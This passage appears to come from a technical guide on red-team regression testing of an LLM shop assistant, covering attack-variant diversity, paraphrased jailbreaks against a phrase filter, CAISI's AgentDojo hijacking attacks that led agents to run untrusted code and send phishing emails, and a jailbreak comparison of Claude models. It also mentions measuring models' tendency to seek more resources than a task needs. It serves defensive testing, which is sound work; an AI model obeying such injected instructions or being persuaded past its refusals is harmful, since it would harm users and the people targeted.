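Here are both measures for six possible sets of ten variants, using Jaccard distance d and similarity 1 − d:

| Ten variants of one seed | Average distance | Vendi score |
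|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one text | 0 | 1 |
| Nine copies of one text and one unrelated text | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Two unrelated texts, five copies of each | 0.56 | 2 |
| Five unrelated texts, two copies of each | 0.89 | 5 |
| Ten unrelated texts | 1 | 10 |
| Ten different texts, every pair at distance 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.2 |

When the number of unrelated texts rises from five to ten, the average distance rises by only 0.11, while the Vendi score doubles. The average distance is also higher for two texts with five copies each than for ten different texts that are all 0.4 apart. Those ten texts would just pass the near-duplicate filter that Moshood and colleagues used, but their Vendi score is equivalent to about four unrelated texts.

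Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how well 21 diversity measures rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by diversity. The sets varied in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, and how different the topics were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, graph entropy averaged 0.88 and the Vendi score 0.77. Average pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against it. A suite of a few hundred attacks is very different from 10,000 encyclopaedia sentences, so the exact ranking of the measures may not carry over.

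The results also depend on how the team measures similarity. A Tamil translation of the audit seed is entirely new when measured by word overlap, but an embedding that captures meaning across languages may place it next to the original. Both results are useful, because the translation is a new input for a filter that looks for English phrases, but it makes the same demand as the original.

Neither measure depends on whether the texts are attacks. A generator could raise both scores by turning the audit seed into ten unrelated questions about kettles. Friedman and Dieng recommend using their score alongside a measure of quality. For the shop, this means calculating the score only on valid variants. Even then, ten very different attacks may all succeed for the same reason.

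### A phrase filter before and after paraphrasing

Maiorano measured how much a defence's results depended on the wording of the test attacks, using four stubs, small servers that imitate an LLM application without containing a model. The first had no defences, and the second had a phrase filter with eight patterns. The third had only budget controls, including a cap on output length and a limit of five requests per second. The fourth combined the filter and the budget controls, required authentication for the list of tools, and removed credentials from replies. By comparing the stubs, a tester can see which group of defences makes a finding disappear.

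Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates. On the stub with only the phrase filter, the results were:

| Type of attack | Templates blocked | Paraphrases blocked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.04 |
| Leaks of the application's instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0.02 |
| Three other types | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 | 1 |
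| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) | 0.004 |

In an earlier run, the two stubs with budget controls appeared to block 98% to 100% of the attacks. The test program had sent 360 requests in quick succession, and it counted a request as a blocked attack whenever a stub rejected it with status code 429 ("too many requests"), as happened with most of them. An attacker who sent one message at a time would not have reached that limit. When Maiorano added a pause of 300 milliseconds between requests, the block rate fell to 0% for the stub with only budget controls and to the phrase filter's rate for the fully defended stub.

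The rate limit also distorted Maiorano's other experiment, which used a fixed set of 17 attacks. The stub with only budget controls produced no jailbreak findings, although none of its defences examined the text. Maiorano explains that earlier requests had already triggered the limit. Leaks of sensitive information disappeared for a similar reason, but Maiorano still credits the budget controls with preventing them.

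*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that most test programs silently record an attempt they can't evaluate, such as a call that ended in an error, as a failed attack. If this happens to 10% of successful attacks, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 effectively has a sensitivity of 0.81. The shop's test program should record these attempts as "not tested" and repeat them.

Even without the rate limit, the paraphrases couldn't have shown much about the filter. It caught only six of the 60 original templates, so the paraphrases could expose a new gap for at most those six. Some drop in detection was also almost inevitable, because the paraphrases had to avoid the originals' trigger words, and such a filter works by matching those words. The experiment shows that a phrase filter is easy to evade, but the drop could be much larger or smaller with another generator or request.

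The p-values overstate the evidence because they treat the five paraphrases of each template as independent. If all five always had the same result, the jailbreak comparison would be 4 of 20 against 1 of 20 (p = 0.34), and the comparison for leaked instructions would be 2 of 8 against 0 of 8 (p = 0.47). The real dependence is probably weaker, but even weak dependence could raise the reported p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 above 0.05.

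Invalid paraphrases are another weakness. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300, and even if all 15 were valid, about 18% of the full set could be invalid. Maiorano argues that the results would remain significant unless more than about 70% had lost their goal, which seems far too optimistic. If just ten of the jailbreak paraphrases that passed the filter were invalid, removing them would leave 5 of 90 blocked and raise the p-value to 0.055.

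Maiorano also placed the full set of defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The block rates were identical to those of the phrase filter alone, and Maiorano concluded that the model's safety training added no measurable protection. But the program counted a response as a refusal only if it had a rejection status code or contained the phrase "cannot help with that", which comes from the filter's stock message. If Gemini had answered that it couldn't share its instructions, the program would have recorded a successful attack.

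The block rates may be identical because the program recognised only the filter's refusals. In an earlier test with 25 templates, Gemini appeared to refuse more attacks than the filter caught. Maiorano attributes this to sampling noise, but a difference in how the program recognised refusals could also explain it. One earlier version of the program searched for "I'm sorry", which also appeared in a stub's default reply to harmless messages. Finding out how often Gemini refused would require reading its replies to the 54 templates and 295 paraphrases that passed the filter.

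In the corrected run, budget controls blocked 0% of the attacks both before and after paraphrasing, so Maiorano's conclusion that they withstand paraphrasing is also unsupported.

### New attacks on AgentDojo

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published better evidence of what a fixed suite can miss. It had added new attacks to AgentDojo, a suite developed at ETH Zurich in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across planted instructions to do something else. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

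CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the suite's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, Slack and banking. Because the attacks were tested on separate tasks, the increase is unlikely to come from choosing attacks that had succeeded by chance. It doesn't measure the value of automated rewriting, though, because human experts designed the attacks for the model being tested.

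CAISI also added goals that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried these out too. The new goals increase the suite's goal coverage, which rewriting the old attacks could not have done.

In a separate test of five injected tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Since the average reached only 80%, some attacks probably work occasionally while others hardly ever do, and repeating the latter won't help much. The averages also combine sending harmless emails with stealing a user's files, so CAISI recommends reporting the success rate of each task as well. The shop similarly needs separate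 figures for refunds and insults.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, though it is not a replication. It analyses a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 newer models in 41 new scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's 81%, because they include every failed attempt by every participant, and most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. The organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

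The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks, but they probably exploit far fewer distinct weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so two attacks that differ by a comma count as two successes. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which would also happen if people kept exploiting the same few weaknesses. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

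CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If the same holds for versions of one application, the shop's team may get more reusable variants by searching against the best-defended version.

### Counting failures that only the variants found

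To avoid counting one weakness many times, the team can group successful attacks that the same fix would probably stop. For example, two messages that pass the filter because it doesn't recognise Tamil belong in the same group, even if their wording is very different.

Suppose the 24 flagged variants fall into nine groups. The seeds, tested on the same version of the assistant, had already exposed three of these groups, which contain 17 of the variants, so most of the 7.5% attack success rate comes from failures the team already knew about. The variants added the other six groups, one with two variants and five with one each.

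This comparison favours the variants, because they had 320 runs and the seeds had only 40. A seed that succeeds one time in ten has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs. Running each seed eight times would give both sets 320 runs and show how many of the six groups needed a new wording. For each discovery, Wei and colleagues measured how far it differed from the seeds and from known attacks, and whether they could trigger it again.

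False alarms can inflate the count even more. The error rates of the shop's judge imply that about six of the 24 flagged responses are false alarms. False alarms often end up in groups of their own because they share no underlying weakness. Suppose a person reads all 24 responses and removes four of the single-variant groups and two variants from the largest group. This leaves 18 variants in five groups, so the variants have added two groups rather than six.

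The groups can also help the team decide whether to generate more variants. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next observation belongs to a group not seen before:

P(new group) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of groups seen exactly once. If all 24 flagged variants are real successes, the estimate is 5/24, or about 21%. The reasoning is that if the team set aside one of the 24 at random, there would be a 5/24 chance that no other variant belonged to its group.

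The 21% is the chance that the next failure belongs to a new group. The chance that the next valid variant reveals a new group is lower, at an estimated 5/320, or about 1.6%, because most variants don't cause a failure. At that rate, the team would need roughly 64 more valid variants to find one new group. If only one single-variant group remains after the check for false alarms, the estimates fall to 1/18 (about 6%) per failure and 1/320 (about 0.3%) per valid variant.

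With only 24 failures, the estimate is very imprecise. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of 1/n on the estimate's average squared error, where n is the number of failures. For 24 failures, this allows a typical error of up to 20 percentage points. A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) holds at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points for 24 failures, which is too large to be informative. Even with 1,000 failures, it would allow an error of 16 points.

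The estimate also depends on how finely the team groups the failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the method to machine-learning systems and treats the choice of categories as a key step. If the shop's team put each language in its own group, more groups would probably contain only one variant, and the estimate would rise even though the assistant hadn't changed. The team should therefore write down its grouping rule before looking at the results.

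Good-Turing assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A generator without feedback comes fairly close to meeting this assumption if its settings stay the same, although variants of one seed are related. A search with feedback violates it, because each success changes what the search tries next. If the search keeps rewriting the same successful attack, that attack's group grows while few groups contain only one variant. The estimate then falls, even if many weaknesses remain untested.

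*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced this use of ecological methods to software testing and examined the bias from feedback in tests with AFL, a fuzzer that uses it. The tests covered six programs and took 8.2 months of computing time. Despite the bias, the estimates became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs. But a fuzzer generates far more inputs than the shop's few hundred variants, so the team should base its estimate only on variants generated without feedback and separately report what the search discovers.

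*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that tests of AI systems usually aim to cover the inputs that a system will receive after deployment. The shop has no random sample of future attacks, so its 21%, even if accurate, applies only to further variants made by the same generator from the same 40 seeds. If the team changes the generator or the seeds, it has to start counting again.

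## Comparing two versions of an application

The shop's team wants to move its assistant to a newer model. Version 1 runs on the old model and version 2 on the new one. Both have the same instructions, tools and filter. The team runs its 320 valid variants, eight per seed, once on each version. The judge flags 24 of version 1's responses (7.5%) and 44 of version 2's (13.75%). This example uses raw counts because they are easier to follow, but correcting for the judge's errors would change both rates.

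The new model may be weaker, the test may have been harder on version 2 than on version 1, or the difference may be chance.

### Which version the variants favour

Frozen variants allow a paired comparison because each one has a result on both versions. A variant that fails on both doesn't affect the difference between them.

However, frozen variants can favour either version. Variants that a search found on version 1 favour version 2, because the search kept only wordings that succeeded against version 1. Frozen variants favour version 1 if developers edited its instructions until it resisted all of them, much as Tursio's developers tuned their prompts to the old model. Frozen variants also become less useful over time, because developers base each repair on the same few hundred texts.

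Fresh variants avoid this ageing and explore more attacks, but a change in the generator can be mistaken for a change in the application. Suppose the team tests version 1 with fresh variants in June and version 2 with new ones in September, and the provider replaces the model behind the generator in between. If the new model writes better attacks, version 2 will look weaker even if it is exactly as resistant as version 1. Even an unchanged generator writes different texts each time, and one set may happen to contain more effective attacks.

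*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability under stated conditions, including the goals, the attacker's resources and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable only if both are valid measurements of the same kind of probability. Otherwise, a larger sample does not help, just as adding patients would not fix a medical trial that reports survival after three years for one treatment and after two years for another.

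A fair comparison gives both versions the same number of attempts per variant. If every variant had a 7.5% chance of success per run, about 32% would succeed at least once in five independent runs. A team that gave version 1 one attempt per variant and version 2 five would therefore see a large regression even if the versions were identical.

Another condition is whether the attack is direct (developed on the system being tested) or transferred (developed on a different system). A test that searches for attacks on version 1 and then replays them on version 2 compares direct attacks on version 1 with transferred attacks on version 2.

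### Running every set of inputs on both versions

A fair comparison runs both versions on the same inputs. The team reruns the frozen variants on both versions, then generates one set of fresh variants without feedback from either version and runs both on that set too. If the generator has improved, the fresh variants are harder for both versions. If version 2 does worse than version 1 on the frozen variants but not on the fresh ones, the frozen set may have favoured version 1.

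For variants found by search, the team searches against each version with the same generator, starting seeds and budget. It confirms the successful variants in new trials, then exchanges them, running each version's variants on the other. Suppose it gets the following results, counted in seeds for which a variant works:

| | Works on version 1 | Works on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by searching against version 1 | 20 | 8 |
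| Found by searching against version 2 | 10 | 22 |

Direct attacks succeed for 20 seeds on version 1 and 22 on version 2, so an attacker who adapts would do about as well against either version. Variants transferred from the other version succeed for 10 seeds on version 1 and 8 on version 2. A team that only replayed version 1's variants would see successes fall from 20 to 8 and wrongly conclude that version 2 was much safer, because that compares direct attacks with transferred ones. For 12 seeds, the variants found on version 2 work only there. These may point to new weaknesses, so someone should read those variants.

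Searches also vary from one run to the next. The team can measure this by searching against version 1 twice and exchanging the variants as if they came from different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how further training changes a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task needs. Kaplan calls a comparison of a model with itself a null test. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question about self-interest twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the shop's team should test both versions in the same period and alternate between them.

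The judge has to stay fixed too, including its model version and instructions. Kaplan argues that a fixed judge's biases largely cancel out in a comparison, unless the change affects only behavior the judge overlooks. For example, if version 2 leaks mainly inside stories and the judge overlooks such leaks, that bias does not cancel out. The team should keep the full responses as well as the verdicts, so that a new judge can reassess both versions if the provider retires the judge's model.

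The versions also need the same settings, unless a setting is the change being tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When both models reasoned before answering, the model trained on harmful advice had a share of acceptable answers about self-interest that was 1.2 points lower, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, its share was 30.4 points lower. If the shop ever turns reasoning off to save money, the team should compare the versions with reasoning on and with it off.

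All of this requires version 1 to still be running. Kim's study of migrations suggests that many teams switch too late, when version 1 is no longer running. They can still compare version 2 with version 1's stored results on frozen variants, but they can't run new variants on version 1 or search against it.

### Testing whether the difference is chance

The simplest calculation treats all 640 results as independent. With n = 320 results per version, failure rates p₁ and p₂, and a combined rate p of 10.6%,

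z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n) = 0.0625 / 0.0244 ≈ 2.6.

If the two versions were equally resistant, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur only about 1% of the time, so by this calculation the regression looks real.

But variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. If m is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between results for the same seed, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

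1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5,

assuming a correlation of 0.5. The 320 variants are then worth only about 71 independent ones, and z falls to 2.6/√4.5 ≈ 1.2. Chance alone would now produce such a difference about 23% of the time.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much grouping increases the standard error on three public benchmarks. The increase was 1.9-fold for MGSM, which repeats the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 3-fold for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. These increases imply correlations of about 0.3 for MGSM and 0.5 for DROP. The correlation may be different for attacks than for these ordinary questions, so the shop's team should estimate it from its own results.

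The figure of 1.2 is too pessimistic because it treats the two versions' results as independent, when both versions received the same variants. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's paired test (1947), which counts only the cases where the two versions differ. If b cases got worse and c got better, and the versions are equally good overall, b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Kübler and colleagues compared a model with a compressed copy of itself and detected a drop in accuracy of 0.79 points with a p-value of 0.00002. In a typical case with 50% accuracy and 10% of the answers changing, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

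Suppose 26 of the shop's variants succeed only against version 2 and 6 only against version 1. McNemar's test on the variants gives a p-value of 0.0005, but this again treats variants of the same seed as independent. The team should therefore compare seeds. Nine seeds have more successful variants on version 2, two have fewer, and 29 are unchanged. The probability of at least 9 heads in 11 tosses is

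(55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 ≈ 0.033.

Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

This test ignores the size of each change, so a seed with five more successes counts as much as a seed with one more. Suppose the nine worse seeds gained 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 successes, and the two better ones lost 2 and 1. If the versions were equally resistant, each change would have been equally likely to go the other way. Of the 2,048 possible combinations of directions, 52 give a net change of at least 20 successes in either direction, so the p-value is 0.025.

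| Analysis | What it uses or ignores | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All results independent | Ignores shared seeds and pairing | 0.01 |
| Adjusted for shared seeds | Ignores pairing | 0.23 |
| McNemar's test on variants | Ignores shared seeds | 0.0005 |
| Seeds, direction of change only | Ignores the size of the changes | 0.065 |
| Seeds, direction and size of change | Uses all three | 0.025 |

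The last two analyses are both defensible but give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, so the team should choose one before it sees the results. It should also decide in advance whether to use a one-sided or two-sided test. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to detect degradation. With that test, nine worse seeds against two better ones would be significant (p = 0.033). A one-sided test is legitimate if the team chose it in advance, but not if the team switches to it after a two-sided test gives 0.065. Free software can do most of these calculations. For example, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of language models.

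If a person confirms that one of version 2's responses contains the secret string, the shop has a real leak regardless of the p-value. The statistical test only helps the team decide whether version 2 is weaker overall.

### More seeds, more variants or more repeats

To detect smaller differences, the team can add seeds, write more variants of each seed or run each variant more often. Writing more variants of the same 40 seeds adds little. If results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, eight variants per seed (320 runs) are equivalent to 71 independent results, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 80. Running four variants of each of 80 seeds also takes 320 runs, but is equivalent to 128 independent results.

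Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. Miller's formula for paired, grouped results gives the shop a standard error of 2.6 points, so it can reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, slightly above the observed rise of 6.25 points. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many seeds, or 160.

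Kaplan used 30 questions per topic, each in six paraphrases, and treated each question with its paraphrases as one unit. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but up to 11 points for a less consistent one. With 35 harmful requests and no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. If the shop tests only its 40 original seeds, once each, and finds no significant change, it may still have missed a large regression.

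Running each question several times reduces the noise that comes from randomness in the responses. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs eventually stop helping because the differences between questions remain. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so a more consistent judge would have improved the precision very little.

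Repeated runs are also the only way to find attacks that rarely work. An attack that succeeds in 2% of independent runs has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs, and the team needs 149 runs for a 95% chance. Fifty runs without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below 5.8%. Fifty runs per version also give little evidence of whether the success rate has changed. If an attack never succeeds in 50 runs on version 1 and succeeds once in 50 on version 2, the leak is real, but the versions may be equally vulnerable. With no successes on version 1, the difference would be significant in a two-sided test only if the attack succeeded at least six times on version 2.

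Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get the same response nearly every time, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero turns each probability into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. It could also hide the 2% attack completely, since the model would give only its most likely response.

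### Slices and CASPER

Kaplan's preliminary run shows why the team should also look at scores on individual slices of the test set. The model's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, but its answers about self-interest got clearly worse. Because Kaplan chose that topic after seeing the result, the main experiment used new questions. The drop in the self-interest score shrank from about 18 points to 12, perhaps partly because the topic had stood out by chance.

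The shop could slice its results by rewriting method. Suppose 5 of its 64 valid translated variants succeed against version 1 and 19 succeed against version 2. Most of the overall rise then comes from translations, so the team should first check how the new model handles other languages. But if the team tests ten slices separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. To confirm the result, it can generate new translations and run them on both versions.

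Testing every slice in full is expensive. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out examples whose results are unlikely to change. In one experiment, this removed almost half of a large benchmark but kept most of the examples whose results changed. Doing the same with attacks would be risky, because it could leave out seeds that the assistant has always refused, where a leak is especially important.

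CASPER, the method by Muse and colleagues, keeps every slice but decides which to examine first. It has two stages:

1. It runs the full suite on the old version and records what the application does at each step. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate groupings, divides the tests into slices. Tests in a slice should involve similar behaviour and should nearly all pass or nearly all fail.
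2. It runs between one and four tests from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes uses the difference in failure rate and the share of the slice tested to predict whether the slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. Slices predicted to be worse come first, ordered by how much the application's behaviour changed.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on an agent that repairs software, using 500 real problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

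| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes improved the average, but each made some slices worse. To evaluate CASPER's ranking of the slices, Muse and colleagues plotted the share of worsened slices found against the share of slices examined, and calculated the area under the curve. CASPER's area was 8% to 34% larger than that of a random order with one test per slice, and 37% to 46% larger with four.

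The comparison favors CASPER. A random order requires no test runs, whereas four tests from each slice already make up 42% to 48% of the suite. Muse and colleagues also tried 12 configurations and reported the best one for each change, so the gains are partly due to luck.

The definition of a worse slice is a bigger problem. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, even by one failure among five tests. They also grouped the tests by their results on the old version. A slice in which every test passed can only stay the same or get worse, so some slices would probably look worse if the old version were rerun unchanged. Counting those slices in such a rerun would serve as a null test.

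The shop could borrow the idea of sampling each slice first, but it would have to replace the signals from the agent's logs, such as how often the agent edits the same file, with signals about attacks, such as whether the assistant tried to call the refund tool. Nobody has shown that CASPER works for attack tests.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three of Anthropic's models on a much larger set of attacks. It first covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a revised report added Fable 5.1. The study tested the models without an application's instructions and filters, so it shows how a model change might affect the shop's assistant but not how the assistant would respond.

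The starting point was 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Four families of attack rewrote them:

- TAP, the tree search by Mehrotra and colleagues.
- PAIR, which refines a single prompt in response to refusals.
- PAP, which rewrites a request once, using persuasion and no feedback.
- Static obfuscation, which applies fixed changes such as encoding the text or splitting it up.

A model scored the responses during each attack. Five models from different companies then judged every response the scorer flagged, and Franco counted a success if at least four of them agreed.

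Static obfuscation hardly ever worked. In 46,956 attempts on each model, it succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco didn't run it on Fable 5.1. Only TAP and PAP covered all the requests on all three models, so the comparison uses those two, with 15,652 attempts per model:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP and PAP, at least 4 of 5 judges agree | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
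| At least 2 of 5 agree | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| All 5 agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew a non-empty reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, non-empty replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, non-empty replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. The gap between the two Fable models is too large for sampling error to explain. It is about 21 standard errors if the attempts are independent, and would still be nearly 5 with a design effect of 20. The uncertainty about the gap comes from how Franco ran the attacks and judged the responses.

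Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if agreement between two of the five judges is enough, but better if three or more must agree. Fable 5 does best under every rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20% of the flagged responses, while the other judges confirmed 58% to 67%, so a rule that requires all five to agree depends mostly on Gemini. No one has checked a large sample by hand. In a small hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the confirmed responses began like refusals but then supplied what the attacker wanted, so a judge or reader who saw only the opening would have misclassified them.

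Franco also separates refusing to engage from resisting an attack. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts. On the TAP attempts it did reply to, it did about as badly as Opus 4.8, so most of its advantage under TAP comes from the empty replies. Under PAP, excluding empty replies barely changes the ranking, and Fable 5.1 remains far more vulnerable than Fable 5.

The adjusted rates exclude only empty replies, so written refusals still count. The models also returned nothing to different requests. If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most dangerous ones, its remaining replies come from a different mix of requests than those of Opus 4.8. An empty reply still prevents a leak, so the rate over all attempts is the better measure of security for the shop. Results on the harmless counterparts would show whether the same model also leaves customers without an answer.

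Averages hide large differences between categories. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, PAP's success rate on requests about criminal and economic harm rose from 0.5% to 15.7%, while TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Opus 4.8 was much weaker than both Fable versions on cybersecurity.

The comparison between the Fable models has a further weakness, because Franco changed the attacker along with the target. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. Both attackers were versions with their safety training removed. If the newer attacker is better, Fable 5.1 looks weaker than it is. Franco also changed the scorer that guides TAP, from a separate model to the attacker itself. The panel confirmed 94% of the TAP responses that the new scorer flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of those that the old one flagged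 for Fable 5. The new scorer may have missed doubtful cases that the panel would have counted, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is.

Franco argues that a better attacker should improve every family of attack about equally, whereas the gap between the Fable models is 16-fold under PAP and "exactly zero" under TAP once empty replies are left out. The report's own results contradict the TAP figure, with rates of 9.74% and 12.07%, a relative increase of about a quarter. The assumption of equal improvement is also doubtful. PAP makes only one attempt, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while TAP can recover from a poor start.

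The fall in the child-safety category is better evidence that the models themselves differ, since a stronger attacker wouldn't explain it. The newer attacker is also similar in size to the old one and from the same family, so it seems unlikely to account for the rise from 33 PAP successes to 597. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but by an unknown amount. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker and scorer would give a much better estimate, but Franco hasn't done this.

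## Building and maintaining the suite in a release process

Comparing two versions reveals only the weaknesses that the team's attacks can expose. The shop's team therefore has to keep collecting seeds, decide how many tests it can run after each change, and agree on which results should stop a release.

### Collecting seeds and shortening them

Seeds come from incidents in the application's logs, reports by customers or outside researchers, and red-team work, in which people deliberately attack the application. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, divides red-team work into two stages. Testers first explore freely, then turn some of the successful attacks into reproducible tests. If ten attacks exploit the same gap in the same way, one or two seeds are enough, because the generator will produce more wordings.

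Suppose the audit seed began as a 14-sentence chat message in the shop's logs. Its sender complained about a kettle, asked about delivery times and claimed to be carrying out an internal audit. The team writes down the goal and replaces names and order numbers with invented ones. It then deletes half the message and checks whether the attack still works. If it doesn't, the team restores that half and tries deleting the other, then smaller pieces. Programmers use a similar procedure, called delta debugging, to shorten inputs that crash a program.

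Because the assistant's responses vary, each deletion needs several runs. If the full message leaks the string in 80% of runs, the team can run each shortened version ten times and accept it when at least six runs leak the string. A version that still works 80% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while one that has dropped to 20% has less than a 1% chance. Testing 15 deletions this way takes 150 runs.

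A short seed shows the generator what it has to preserve. With a longer one, an irrelevant detail, such as a complaint about a kettle, might turn up in all ten variants. But the team shortens the seed by testing deletions on one version of the application, and a sentence that made no difference there may matter on the next model. The team should therefore keep the original message as one of the frozen variants. If the vulnerable version is no longer running, the team can't test deletions and has to store the whole message.

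After that, the generator produces ten variants of the new seed, and the team checks that they still pursue its goal.

### What to run, and how much it costs

Zhou's framework, meant for regulated software such as clinical research systems, includes a frozen regression suite of core tasks and earlier failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. A new model provider calls for the full suite and more red-team work, while a small change to a prompt may need only part of the suite. New responses must obey the same rules as the old ones but don't have to match them word for word. Zhou hasn't evaluated the framework across organisations and sets no thresholds, so each team has to choose its own.

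The shop's team could divide its tests like this:

| Occasion | Tests | Application runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every change, and once a day | One frozen variant per seed and all 40 harmless counterparts, once each on the new version | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Before a release | 320 frozen variants, 5 repeats, 2 versions | 3,200 |
| | 400 fresh variants, 1 run, 2 versions | 800 |
| | 40 harmless counterparts, 5 repeats, 2 versions | 400 |
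| Once a month | Feedback search from 10 of the 40 seeds, including new trials of the best variants | 10 × 310 = 3,100 |

Each set requires one application run per variant, per repeat, per version, plus one judge call per response if a model does the judging. The release test therefore takes 4,400 application runs, up to 4,400 judge calls and 40 generator calls, or up to 8,840 in total. The total is higher if the assistant calls its model several times per run, for example to look up an order before replying. The small set needs few calls per change, but for a team that makes 50 changes a month, it needs almost as many calls each month as one release test.

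If a change creates a weakness that one variant in the small set exploits in 20% of runs, the next run will probably miss it. Ten runs have an 89% chance of catching it, so frequent small tests are worthwhile. The daily run is for changes on the provider's side. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* cites Anthropic's report on bugs in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, about 13 of the 80 runs would be affected.

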